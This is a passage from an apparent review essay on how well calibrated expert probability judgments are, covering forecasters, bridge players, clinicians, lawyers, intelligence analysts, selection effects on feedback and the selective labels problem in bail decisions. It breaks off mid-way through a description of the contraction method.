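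### Where forecasters' calibration breaks down

Commercial forecasts can be badly calibrated even though they cover the same weather and the outcomes are known just as quickly. Bickel and Kim examined about 169,000 rain forecasts that The Weather Channel, an American television and internet company, issued for 42 places in 2004–06. The company gave a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23.2% and it rained 18.0% of the time.

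The bias may not reflect what the company's meteorologists believed, because they didn't set the probabilities directly. A meteorologist would change a description, such as from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that fit the new words. Every probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated 5% and 25% as nearly the same. Outcome feedback can't improve probabilities much if the people who receive it don't set them.

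The meteorologists rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, and these largely automated forecasts had problems too. For eight days ahead, the company gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times, and its Brier score was worse than if it had always stated the base rate. Bickel and Kim infer that the meteorologists added considerable skill to the shorter-range forecasts. Their inference is indirect, because they compared edited forecasts for the next few days with unedited ones for the following week. Rain a week away is harder to predict, though that alone shouldn't harm calibration.

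Forecasters' calibration also varies with the subject. Their weakness on hail may come from having fewer cases to learn from, since hail is rarer than rain and can fall where nobody records it. Their advantage seems to disappear outside meteorology. In a 1985 study, Gideon Keren found that weather forecasters were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions. Their good calibration in forecasting must therefore come from something about the task rather than from general caution or realism.

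### Expert and amateur bridge players

Bridge allows a closer comparison, because experts and amateurs judge the same kind of event. Two pairs compete, and each player holds 13 cards that the others can't see. In an auction, the pairs bid on how many of the 13 rounds, or "tricks", they will try to win, and the winning bid becomes the contract. One member of the winning pair, the declarer, plays both their own cards and those of their partner, the "dummy". The other pair, the defenders, try to defeat the contract. Estimating the chance of success matters throughout, because an ambitious contract earns more points but fails more often.

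Keren's *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987) asked players after the bidding how likely the contract was to succeed. Sixteen experts gave 448 estimates, which averaged 4.6 percentage points below the share of contracts that succeeded. Twenty-eight amateurs gave 672 estimates, which averaged 10.7 points too high. Contracts that experts called certain always succeeded, while those that amateurs called certain succeeded 78% of the time.

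The experts' slight underconfidence could be due to chance, which can produce a gap of about six points with 448 independent estimates. Estimates aren't fully independent if several players judge the same deal. The amateurs' gap is about twice as large as chance would normally produce with 672 estimates.

According to Keren, some experts are well calibrated because the items they judge are related to each other. Judging the chance of rain tomorrow is much like judging it today, and one bridge contract is much like another, so a person who was too sure in one case can correct the next. General-knowledge questions cover a mixture of topics, so someone who is wrongly certain about the length of a river learns almost nothing about how sure to be of a painter's date of birth. This would explain why the forecasters lost their advantage when Keren gave them such questions.

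It is hard to say in advance which items are related. The chance of rain at a point and the chance of rain somewhere in the same city look closely related, but the St. Louis forecasters were reliable on only one of them. In Denver, temperature ranges were a new format, yet two of the four forecasters handled them well. Without an independent measure of relatedness, researchers may be tempted to call items related whenever experts are well calibrated on them. Relatedness also can't be enough by itself to produce good calibration, because Keren's amateurs judged the same kind of related items as his experts but were less well calibrated.

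A larger study found the same weakness in amateurs. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, collected 2,318 forecasts from 190 players at four amateur tournaments in Warsaw. After the auction and before play began, players privately wrote down their estimate of the chance that the contract would succeed. All four players at a table could take part, and each forecast an average of about 12 of the 27 deals.

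The forecasts averaged 68.8%, which the regression results imply was roughly eight points too high. This average error understates how poorly calibrated the players were. About 40% of the contracts they considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded, and only about 75% of those they considered certain or almost certain did. Keren had found a similar figure for the latter, 78%, more than thirty years earlier. The players' probabilities rose with the actual chance of success, but they were much too extreme.

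Wishful thinking doesn't explain this. Krawczyk and Wilamowski expected declarers, who want the contract to succeed, to be more optimistic than defenders, who want it to fail. But declarers, defenders and dummies made very similar forecasts on average.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski also tested whether players would do better if they were paid for accuracy. At two of the tournaments, three randomly chosen participants received 100 złoty each (about €23) regardless of accuracy. At the other two, the three winners received between 0 and 200 złoty depending on their Brier scores. The incentive made no detectable difference. They take this to suggest that the players lacked the ability, rather than the motivation, to do better, but acknowledge that the rewards may have been too small and that the players may have been trying hard anyway.

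The rewards were very small. About 40 people took part in each of the tournaments that paid for accuracy, so a player had roughly an 8% chance of winning. If the payment rose in proportion to the score, improving one's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20 would add 10 złoty to the prize, or less than one złoty (about €0.20) on average given the chance of winning. The players also didn't know exactly how accuracy would affect the payment. Everyone at a tournament had the same incentive, so the test compares two tournaments with two others that used different deals. The test gives little reason to expect a substantial reward to fail.

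### Why experts might differ from amateurs

Amateur bridge players get better feedback than people in most professions. They learn the result of each deal within minutes, nobody can dispute it, and the next deal poses a similar problem. Yet amateurs are still poorly calibrated, so prompt, clear feedback isn't enough to produce good calibration.

Experts have played more, but a shortage of deals seems unlikely to be the main obstacle for amateurs. Someone who plays one 27-deal tournament a week sees about 1,400 results a year. If only 75% of the contracts a player considers certain succeed, the player could see this from a written record after a few dozen such contracts. Practice may still help in other ways, since experts learn more from the bidding and can better picture the hidden cards, which gives them better grounds for calling a contract certain.

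Selection could produce the same difference without any learning. A player who treats contracts with a 75% chance as certain will bid too high, lose points and be less likely to reach expert level. Keren's experts may therefore have been better judges of probability from the start. Meteorology also selects people, since forecasters need a degree or equivalent training and must be comfortable with statistics.

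Attention to probability is the explanation that best fits both groups. Krawczyk and Wilamowski point out that bridge players rarely put an explicit figure on a contract's chances, and never say it aloud before the play is over. An amateur who thinks "this should be fine" and then fails can blame the cards, with no stated probability to check that excuse against. Serious players learn the odds, such as the 68% chance that five missing cards will split three and two between the opponents. When a plan that depends on such a split fails, they know that it should fail about one time in three. The odds give a bridge expert a sound starting figure before any personal judgment, much as statistical guidance does for a forecaster.

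But that explanation is an inference from how the two groups work, because neither bridge study measured how much its players thought in probabilities. Keren compared different people at different levels rather than following anyone from amateur to expert, so his results can't separate attention to probability from selection or practice. The Warsaw players wrote down probabilities and then saw the results, but only for one tournament. A dozen forecasts each is far too few to learn much about one's own calibration.

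## Field studies of clinicians and other professionals

Doctors, like weather forecasters, routinely judge uncertain cases, but they seldom learn how a case turned out. If feedback keeps forecasters calibrated, doctors should be less well calibrated, and most studies find that they are. Lawyers and political experts are also overconfident. However, these professions differ from forecasting in many ways besides feedback, and one group of Canadian intelligence analysts was well calibrated without any systematic record of its accuracy.

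### Physicians' estimates of disease

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) found that physicians treating outpatients with possible pneumonia overestimated the chance that patients had it. But the physicians' estimates reflected which symptoms were better predictors, and they appeared to account correctly for how common pneumonia was. A physician like this can identify the patients who most need an X-ray and still overestimate every patient's chance of having pneumonia.

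One possible cause is that doctors give too little weight to normal findings. In a later paper, *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead reported that physicians misused these findings in patients with an acute cough. They suggested that people find it hard to reason about absent problems, and that patients mostly talk about what is wrong. A doctor who counts a fever as evidence for pneumonia, but doesn't count a normal temperature as evidence against it, will overestimate how likely pneumonia is.

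For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners. Most were doctors, and about half were residents, who are still in supervised training. Each read four short cases and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table gives their median estimates, followed in brackets by the range that published research supports.

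| Condition and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

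Every estimate in the table is too high. To find out why, Morgan and colleagues separated the starting estimate from the adjustment for the test result. The adjustment is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A test result multiplies the odds by a number called the likelihood ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

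A practitioner who goes from 80% to 95% after a positive X-ray has moved from odds of 4 to odds of 19, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. The correct ratio, according to research, is about 2.6. With that ratio and the same 80% start, the practitioner would still have reached 91%. Starting from 33% and overreacting to the X-ray would have given about 70%, which is much closer to the truth. For pneumonia, most of the error was therefore in the starting estimate. With the exercise test, the practitioners also badly misread the result, treating a positive test as multiplying the odds by 21 when it should slightly more than double them.

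These errors could affect patients. After a negative X-ray, 73% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia. Most would also have prescribed them for the man in the urinary case if his culture had been positive, although he had no pain or difficulty urinating.

The survey doesn't measure calibration in the strict sense, because it compares estimates for invented patients with averages from the literature rather than with real outcomes. Doctors now distinguish bacteria in the urine without symptoms from an infection, and Morgan and colleagues suggest that some of the high estimates in the urinary case may reflect the older usage. Many of the practitioners also worked in academic hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker, so an estimate that is wrong for a typical patient may be more accurate for the patients they usually see.

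Experience made little difference. Senior doctors' median starting estimate for pneumonia was 85%, against 80% for residents. Their estimate for breast cancer was somewhat better, at 2% against 5%, but still several times too high. One participant said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". If that attitude is common, doctors resemble the amateur bridge players, who also rarely put a number on their chances.

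### Confidence in a diagnosis

Other researchers ask doctors to make a diagnosis and rate their confidence in it. Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 physicians two easier and two harder written cases. According to Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013), the physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only slightly, from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10.

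A confidence rating of 7.2 out of 10 isn't necessarily a 72% probability, so these figures don't measure exactly how overconfident the physicians were. Four cases is also a very small sample. But however the scale is read, the physicians were only slightly less confident in diagnoses that were almost always wrong than in diagnoses that were right about half the time.

Recent studies have found similar patterns, though with less extreme cases. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants judged seven cases. Average confidence ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. In a 2025 study of facial skin lesions, *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, accuracy roughly followed participants' ratings of difficulty but not their confidence. Participants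 were right about many lesions they had rated easy, even when they said they weren't confident. This suggests that clinicians may know more about their chance of error than their stated confidence shows.

*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviews 77 studies found through a search in February 2024. Only 33 of them analyzed calibration. In these, clinicians' confidence often didn't match their accuracy. Some clinicians were overconfident, and others, including some trainees, were underconfident. More experienced clinicians weren't consistently better calibrated, although in some studies they were better at recognizing complex cases and lowering their confidence. Most of the 77 studies used written cases because researchers then know the right answer, but such cases may not represent clinical work well. In one study, nurses were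 less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

Overconfidence on hard cases also occurs outside medicine. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in a 1981 review of calibration research that overconfidence increases with the difficulty of the task. One explanation is that people need the same knowledge to judge how likely an answer is to be right as they need to find it. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a dermatology study, makes this argument about doctors' diagnoses. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease can't allow for the chance that the patient has it. Doctors might gain that knowledge from feedback, but they might also gain it from a textbook.

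### Lawyers, finance executives and political experts

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to state a minimum goal for a case set for trial and estimate their chance of achieving it, then compared the estimates with the outcomes. UCI News reported in *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* that lawyers who were 86–100% confident met their goals 70% of the time, so they were overconfident by 16 to 30 percentage points. Calibration didn't improve with years of practice, according to the abstract quoted in *Are lawyers any good at predicting the outcomes of their cases?* Asking some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail didn't improve it either.

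Lawyers often wait a long time to learn whether they met their goals, so their overconfidence could result from slow feedback, but there are other plausible causes. A lawyer's job is to argue for one side, and students randomly assigned to one side of a dispute also tend to overestimate the strength of that side's case. Case selection may also contribute, because overly optimistic lawyers are more likely to turn down an early settlement. Overestimates are therefore probably more common among cases still set for trial than among all cases.

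Finance executives get much clearer feedback when they predict the stock market, since anyone can look up what it did. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey asked American finance executives for ranges that should have contained the market's return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. People very often give ranges that are too narrow. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time typically missed it 20–50% of the time. As with the economic forecasters, the unpredictability of what they were forecasting doesn't explain the executives' overconfidence, since they could have given wider ranges.

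Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts also found overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014) report in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that even his best forecasters' probabilities accounted for only about 20% of the variation in what happened. Tetlock has since cautioned against generalizing from these results. In *Judging political judgment* (2014), he and Barbara Mellers explain that the experts did worst on long-range forecasts, often for five years or more, and when they held strong theories and didn't feel accountable for being wrong. An expert who waits five years for a result gets little feedback, but a five-year forecast is also harder than a six-month one, so the study can't separate the effect of limited feedback from that of difficulty.

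### Judging the case and neglecting the base rate

Derek Koehler, Lyle Brenner and Dale Griffin proposed in 2002 that experts' miscalibration follows a pattern that arises because people focus on how strongly the evidence in a particular case points to an outcome. In their account, people pay too little attention to how common the outcome is (the base rate) and to how well that kind of evidence usually predicts it, and feedback plays no direct role.

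Suppose a patient's symptoms are four times as common in people with a disease as in people without it (a likelihood ratio of 4). A doctor who considers only the symptoms might give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. That is right if half of the doctor's patients have the disease. If only 10% do, the true probability is 31%, and if 90% do, it is 97%. So a doctor who reads the symptoms correctly but ignores how common the disease is will give too high a probability for a rare disease and too low a probability for a common one.

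Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, describe a formal version of this idea called random support theory. Each possible outcome receives some amount of support from the evidence, and the judged probability of outcome A rather than B is

P(A) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

The amount of support varies from case to case. A judge can be perfectly calibrated, but only by adjusting two things to the environment. The support for an outcome should be higher in general when the outcome is common, and it should vary more between cases when the evidence is more informative. People who judge each case on its own don't adjust either of these enough, which leads to four predictions:

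| Environment | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| The outcome is rare | Probabilities are too high |
| The outcome is common | Probabilities are too low |
| The evidence predicts the outcome poorly | Probabilities are too close to 0 and 1 |
| The evidence predicts the outcome well | Probabilities are too close to the middle |

Åstebro and Koehler tested the account on experts at a Canadian center that advises inventors. The experts rated each new product idea on 37 features, such as likely demand, and intuitively combined the ratings into a forecast of whether it would reach the market. The success of new products is hard to predict and most fail, so under the account the forecasts should be too high and too extreme. Åstebro and Koehler followed up 559 ideas and found both errors, although the experts ranked the ideas well. The experts were trained, followed a structured process and routinely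 consulted a large library of past reviews. But those reviews mainly show what earlier experts thought, and may not necessarily show how often products succeed.

In *Assessing Physicians' Estimates of the Probability of Coronary Artery Disease* (1992), physicians estimated the chance of heart disease in 250 patients about to have an exercise test. Their estimates were too high for groups in which the disease was rare and too low for groups in which it was common. Base-rate neglect would produce this pattern, but so would a reluctance to give very high or very low figures.

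Morgan and colleagues included a question that isolates the problem better, because it gave practitioners all the information they needed, including the base rate, and knowledge of real patients could not have misled them. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result in 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people there would be one true positive and about 50 false ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having the disease, but the practitioners' median answer was 95%.

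On the other hand, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's physicians seemed to use base rates correctly and still overestimated pneumonia. Weather forecasters don't fit the case-based account well either. Rain falls in roughly a fifth of forecast periods in the United States, so forecasters who neglected the base rate should give probabilities that are too high, but the Weather Service's were slightly too low. Forecasters have statistical guidance that already allows for how often it rains, and they see the outcomes every day. Feedback may therefore be one way people learn to stop neglecting base rates, which would make the two explanations compatible. Unlike the feedback explanation, though, the case-based account implies that a professional could be well calibrated without feedback if the base rate is near 50% and the evidence is about as informative as people tend to assume.

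Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, note that random error in people's probability judgments can explain much of the observed miscalibration, though not all of it. For example, if a doctor's estimates of the chance of a disease average 70% but are sometimes 90% and sometimes 50% for no good reason, fewer than 90% of the patients given the 90% estimate will have the disease. The doctor will look overconfident even without a consistent tendency to overestimate.

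### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Doctors may also overestimate the chance of disease because they worry more about missing it than about treating a healthy patient. Untreated pneumonia can be fatal, whereas unnecessary antibiotics usually do less harm. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of disease is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harm of not treating (0.1 × 9) equals the expected harm of treating (0.9 × 1).

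This explains why a doctor might treat a patient who probably isn't ill, but the doctor doesn't have to misstate the probability to do so. The doctor could say "there's a 15% chance of pneumonia, so I'm prescribing antibiotics." The consequences of a wrong decision would distort the estimate only if doctors don't separate how likely the disease is from whether to treat it, for instance if they say "probably pneumonia" to mean "worth treating as pneumonia". Morgan and colleagues suggest something like this for infections, for which doctors often rightly prescribe antibiotics when the chance of disease is only moderate.

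The best evidence that the consequences of giving a forecast affect doctors' estimates comes from predictions of how long patients will live. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* reports that physicians tended to overpredict survival, and that the bias grew when they had to tell the patient the forecast. The patient's condition is the same either way, so the additional bias presumably comes from the consequences of telling the patient. But the physicians' own beliefs were also poorly calibrated, so the consequences of giving bad news don't fully explain the overprediction.

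The fact that a missed diagnosis can do more harm than a false alarm can't explain all of the medical results. A low answer to the question about an imaginary disease that affects 1 in 1,000 would harm nobody, yet practitioners' answers were nearly fifty times too high. Fear of missing something also doesn't explain why Meyer's physicians were so sure of their wrong diagnoses, since it should make a doctor less sure of a diagnosis in a difficult case and more inclined to keep looking for alternatives.

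The explanation is also hard to test, because researchers can usually find a motive that fits the error. They can attribute overestimates of pneumonia to the danger of missing a case, and overestimates of survival to the pain of bad news. To test the explanation properly, they would have to measure how doctors weigh the two kinds of error first, then check whether those who most fear missing a disease give the highest probabilities.

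### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Between 2005 and 2011, internal versions of the analysts' reports included numerical probabilities for their forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Subject experts from outside the analysts' division later determined the outcomes, which were clear for 1,514 forecasts.

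The analysts did very well. Their probability was on the correct side of 50% in 94% of the forecasts. Their Brier score was 0.074, made up of 0.016 for reliability, 0.182 for resolution and 0.240 for uncertainty. The reliability figure means their stated probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points from the observed frequencies, compared with about 17 points for Tetlock's experts. Most of this error was underconfidence. For example, events they gave a 75% chance happened closer to 90% of the time.

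The analysts' good calibration is a problem for the feedback explanation because their unit gave them no systematic feedback on their accuracy. This is normal in intelligence work, where most organizations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) observe in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

Mandel and Barnes think that accountability may have had a similar effect to feedback. Analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical readers, and knew that a serious mistake would have bad consequences. Managers reviewed each forecast, often after colleagues had commented on it, so the probabilities reflect the work of several people. This may help explain why the officials in Friedman's survey, who answered quickly and alone, were so much more overconfident. It could also explain why the analysts were especially cautious about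 the most important questions.

However, analysts without systematic feedback could still learn how their forecasts turned out. An analyst who forecasts that two countries won't go to war in the next six months will certainly hear about it if they do. Most of the forecasts were for less than six months ahead, and they concerned events that the analysts followed for a living. The analysts lacked a count of how often, for example, their 75% forecasts came true. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people can be fairly well calibrated without performance feedback than that they can be without learning outcomes. A count might also have corrected the underconfidence. When Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability with a more extreme one, such as 90% in place of 75%, the typical error fell from about 13 percentage points to 5. They chose the replacements using the same forecasts, though,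 so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

The forecasts may also have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers point out that on more than half of them, the analysts were either exactly right or off by only 0.1. Mandel and Barnes had tried to allow for difficulty, and found that the analysts were more underconfident on harder questions, the opposite of the usual pattern. But their experts rated difficulty after the outcomes were known, when a surprising event can seem to have been obvious. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found very good calibration in another 2,013 forecasts, which the analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". It found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason for the good calibration.

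The case-based account offers another explanation of the analysts' results. Their forecasts distinguished extremely well between events that happened and events that didn't, and the account predicts underconfidence when outcomes are that predictable. The uncertainty figure of 0.240 also implies that about 40% or 60% of the forecasted events happened, and neglecting a base rate so close to half would do little harm. The account doesn't explain why the analysts were more underconfident on harder questions, where the evidence should have been less informative. But it does show that people can be well calibrated overall without having learned to be.

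### Why comparing professions can't settle the question

Wright and colleagues explain differences between experts by how "learnable" their task is. In their account, a task is learnable if it offers background data and a good model of the subject as well as feedback. They list bridge players and forecasters of interest rates and horse races among the well calibrated, and clinical psychologists and judges of maize among the poorly calibrated. Weather forecasters have all three conditions, so their success doesn't show which matters most.

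Differences in base rates alone can make equally biased professionals look very different. For example, two doctors might both overstate the odds of disease by a factor of four. If half of the first doctor's patients have the disease, that doctor will estimate 80%, which is off by 30 percentage points. If the second doctor works in screening, where 2% of patients have it, the estimate will be about 8%, which is off by fewer than 6.

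The studies also used different measures. Forecasters gave probabilities of rain, Meyer's physicians rated their confidence out of 10, and the lawyers estimated their chance of reaching goals they had set themselves. A lawyer could have become better calibrated just by choosing a more modest goal. Lawyers and doctors also work to change the outcomes they predict, which weather forecasters can't do.

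Plentiful feedback is not always enough. Wright and colleagues cite a study of blackjack dealers by Willem Wagenaar and Gideon Keren. The dealers saw thousands of hands a week but were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands occur, perhaps because they had no reason to pay attention. Unlike bridge experts, dealers don't need to know the odds to do their job.

There are perhaps a dozen professions to compare, and they differ in at least as many ways, so almost any explanation will fit most of the cases. Comparing experienced and inexperienced members of one profession removes some of these differences, but years of practice are a poor measure of feedback, since a doctor can work for decades without hearing what happened to most patients. A clearer test would be to have members of a profession judge the same cases and tell only some of them, chosen at random, the outcomes.

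## Outcomes that are hidden or changed by the judgment itself

In the 1950s, while serving in a psychological research unit of the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed officer candidates using field tests, other observations and an interview. Kahneman and Klein recount that he felt strongly that he knew each candidate, and was sure he could predict how well they would do in training and eventually in combat. He went on trusting his assessments despite the training school's figures. He called this the illusion of validity, meaning confidence in one's judgments that their accuracy doesn't justify.

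Figures like the training school's can understate an assessor's skill if the school admits only some candidates, because nobody sees how the rejected candidates would have done. For example, if assessments correlated 0.30 with performance among all candidates and the school admitted only the half rated highest, the correlation among those admitted would be about 0.19. That drop is large, but not enough to make a good assessment look worthless.

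Kahneman received the figures, but most people who select others see only how the people they chose turn out. Those results can look like evidence of skill even when the selectors have none.

### How a worthless judgment can look successful

In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth published a formal model of how the illusion of validity persists. Hillel Einhorn was a psychologist at the University of Chicago, and his co-author was the Robin Hogarth who later wrote about wicked environments. Their model concerns people who judge cases, act on those judgments, and then use the outcomes to decide how good their judgment is. The success rate they observe depends on four things:

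- the base rate, meaning the share of all cases that would succeed
- the share of cases they select
- the accuracy of their judgment
- the effect of being selected, for example through training or extra attention

An employer's skill at hiring is how accurately it judges applicants, but the people it hires can succeed for other reasons. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, half of them would succeed without training, and the employer can't tell which half. It hires 100, in effect at random, so about 50 of them would succeed without training. But the employer trains them well, and 80 succeed. It sees those 80 successes but never learns that, of the 900 applicants it rejected, about 450 would have succeeded without training and about 720 with it.

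If this employer gives each new hire an 80% chance of success, a calibration curve will show perfect calibration. But the employer wrongly believes that the rejected applicants would have done worse, which is an error about resolution. The employer can't discover this error from the company's records because they don't include anyone who was rejected.

The base rate and the share selected matter even without training. The table compares an employer with no skill to one whose ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with applicants' later performance, on the assumption that ratings and performance both follow a bell curve.

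| Applicants who would succeed | Applicants hired | Success rate seen with no skill | Success rate seen with some skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 37% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 87% |

An employer with no skill who fills an easy job sees 80% of hires succeed, while a fairly skilled employer who fills a hard job sees at most 37% succeed in these examples. If both judge their skill by their results, the unskilled employer will be more confident.

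*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981), a later review, reports that the model produced overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions. This shows that outcome feedback can sustain such overconfidence, but not how often it does so in practice. An employer could avoid this overconfidence by asking how the rejected applicants would have done.

The review gives reasons to think people often don't ask. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, the psychologist William Estes found that people remembered how many times something happened rather than its share of all cases. Working out the share requires attention to the times it didn't happen. A manager who remembers 40 good hires out of 80 might therefore feel more successful than one who remembers 9 out of 10. People also tend not to look for evidence against their beliefs. Einhorn and Hogarth ask how many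 people test their political views by reading newspapers that oppose them.

The same problem can arise in shopping. Someone who buys only products that meet a minimum standard on every feature may conclude that the rule is good if the purchases turn out well, though most of the products it excluded might have been just as satisfactory. Einhorn called situations like this "outcome-irrelevant learning structures" because good outcomes give little or no evidence about whether the rule behind them is good.

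### Judgments that help to make themselves true

Even people who see every outcome can misjudge their own accuracy if their judgments affect what happens. *Behavioral Decision Theory* gives the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can predict which customers will tip well, and gives those customers better service. Suppose that 60% of customers leave a good tip after good service and 30% after poor service, and that the waiter's guesses are worthless. He will still find that 60% of the customers he expected to be generous tip well, compared with 30% of the others, which seems to confirm his skill.

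The waiter could test whether he has any skill at predicting tips by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If his guesses are worthless, tips will depend only on the service. If the customers he expected to tip well tip more than others who got the same service, he has some skill.

Einhorn and Hogarth point out that by experimenting, the waiter risks losing income if his judgment is accurate. He loses money on average only if good service has more effect on the customers he would normally favor than on the others. If it raises everyone's chance of tipping well by 30 percentage points, for example, moving it from one customer to another doesn't change his average income. The waiter can't know beforehand how service affects different customers, and Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understood the problem would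 always choose to test their judgment.

Hogarth's physician spread typhoid by examining the patients he suspected of having it. He was in the same position as the waiter, with much worse consequences. Complete records of the ward would have made him look like an excellent diagnostician, since the patients he suspected fell ill more often than those he left alone. More experience would only have increased his confidence. He could have discovered the mistake by leaving some of the suspected patients unexamined, or by washing his hands and seeing his predictions fail.

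### What people assume about outcomes they don't see

Most theories of how people learn from experience assume that they see all outcomes or a representative sample of them. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants learned a simple decision task from selective feedback, which gave them a biased sample of outcomes. Contrary to a common concern, this didn't impair their performance. Participants reconstructed their experience using what they knew about the task in general, rather than just remembering the outcomes they had seen.

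When people don't learn an outcome, they fill it in with what they expected, which Elwin and colleagues call "constructivist coding". For example, an employer who rejects an applicant as unsuitable will remember the applicant as someone who would have failed.

Filling in outcomes this way can make people overconfident without making their decisions worse. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants would succeed, and two employers each accept 500. One employer judges 80% of the applicants correctly, and the other guesses.

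| | Employer who is right 80% of the time | Employer who guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants who succeed | 400 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Rejected applicants who would have failed | 400 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Actual accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Apparent accuracy if every rejection counts as correct | 90% | 75% |

Both employers don't see half of their mistakes. The skilled employer still makes good decisions, and seeing the missing outcomes would do little more than give them a more realistic view of their accuracy. The other employer's decisions are worthless but appear to be right three times out of four. The finding that performance didn't suffer is therefore compatible with Einhorn and Hogarth's concern about confidence.

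The finding also comes from a simple laboratory task. People can fill in missing outcomes well if they already have a roughly correct idea of how the task works. If they don't, selective feedback corrects only some of their errors. An employer who expects too much of graduates from a certain college will hire some and be disappointed, but one who expects too little will hire none and never find out. Bad luck can have the same effect. If half of that college's graduates do well, there is a one in four chance that the first two hires will both fail. An employer who then stops hiring from the college may believe for an entire career that its graduates are poor.

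### Missing outcomes in bail records

Researchers who use records of past decisions have the same difficulty. Much of their work concerns bail in the United States, where a judge decides whether an arrested person can go home before trial. The court learns whether a released defendant comes back for trial or is arrested again, but nobody learns what would have happened if a jailed defendant had been released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. A "label" is the recorded outcome a computer program learns from, and the labels are selective because past decisions determined which cases have one.

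The records give judges a lopsided view of their mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge and the newspapers may hear about it, but no event reveals that a jailed defendant would have returned to court and caused no trouble. A judge who learned only from visible mistakes would therefore have reasons to become stricter and none to become more lenient.

Bail can also change the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that judges often set a sum of money that the defendant must provide to be released. Defendants who pay have a financial reason to return to court, so their behavior doesn't show what they would have done without that incentive. Those who can't pay may stay in jail, so whose outcomes are missing depends on who has money as well as on whom the judge thought dangerous.

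Comparing lenient and strict judges can recover some of the missing outcomes. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, every judge sees similar defendants. Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 cases. The strict judge releases 800 people, of whom 136 miss their court date. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss it. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, then the extra 100 defendants account for the extra 44 missed dates. So among the defendants whom only the strict judge would jail, 56% would have appeared in court.

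This estimate does not cover the 100 defendants whom both judges would jail. Anywhere from none to all of them might have missed their court date, so if everyone had been released, the total number of missed court dates would have been between 180 and 280. Data from a judge who released almost everyone would narrow that range a great deal. The estimate also depends on the judges agreeing about who is most dangerous. If the lenient judge is lenient toward young defendants and strict toward older ones, the two groups of released people differ in more than size, and the subtraction no longer works.

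Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency to compare human decisions with a computer model's predictions, in a method they call contraction:

1. Start with the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since all their outcomes are known.
2. Have the model rank them by risk, and remove the riskiest 100 as if they had been jailed. This leaves 800, the same number that the strict judge released.
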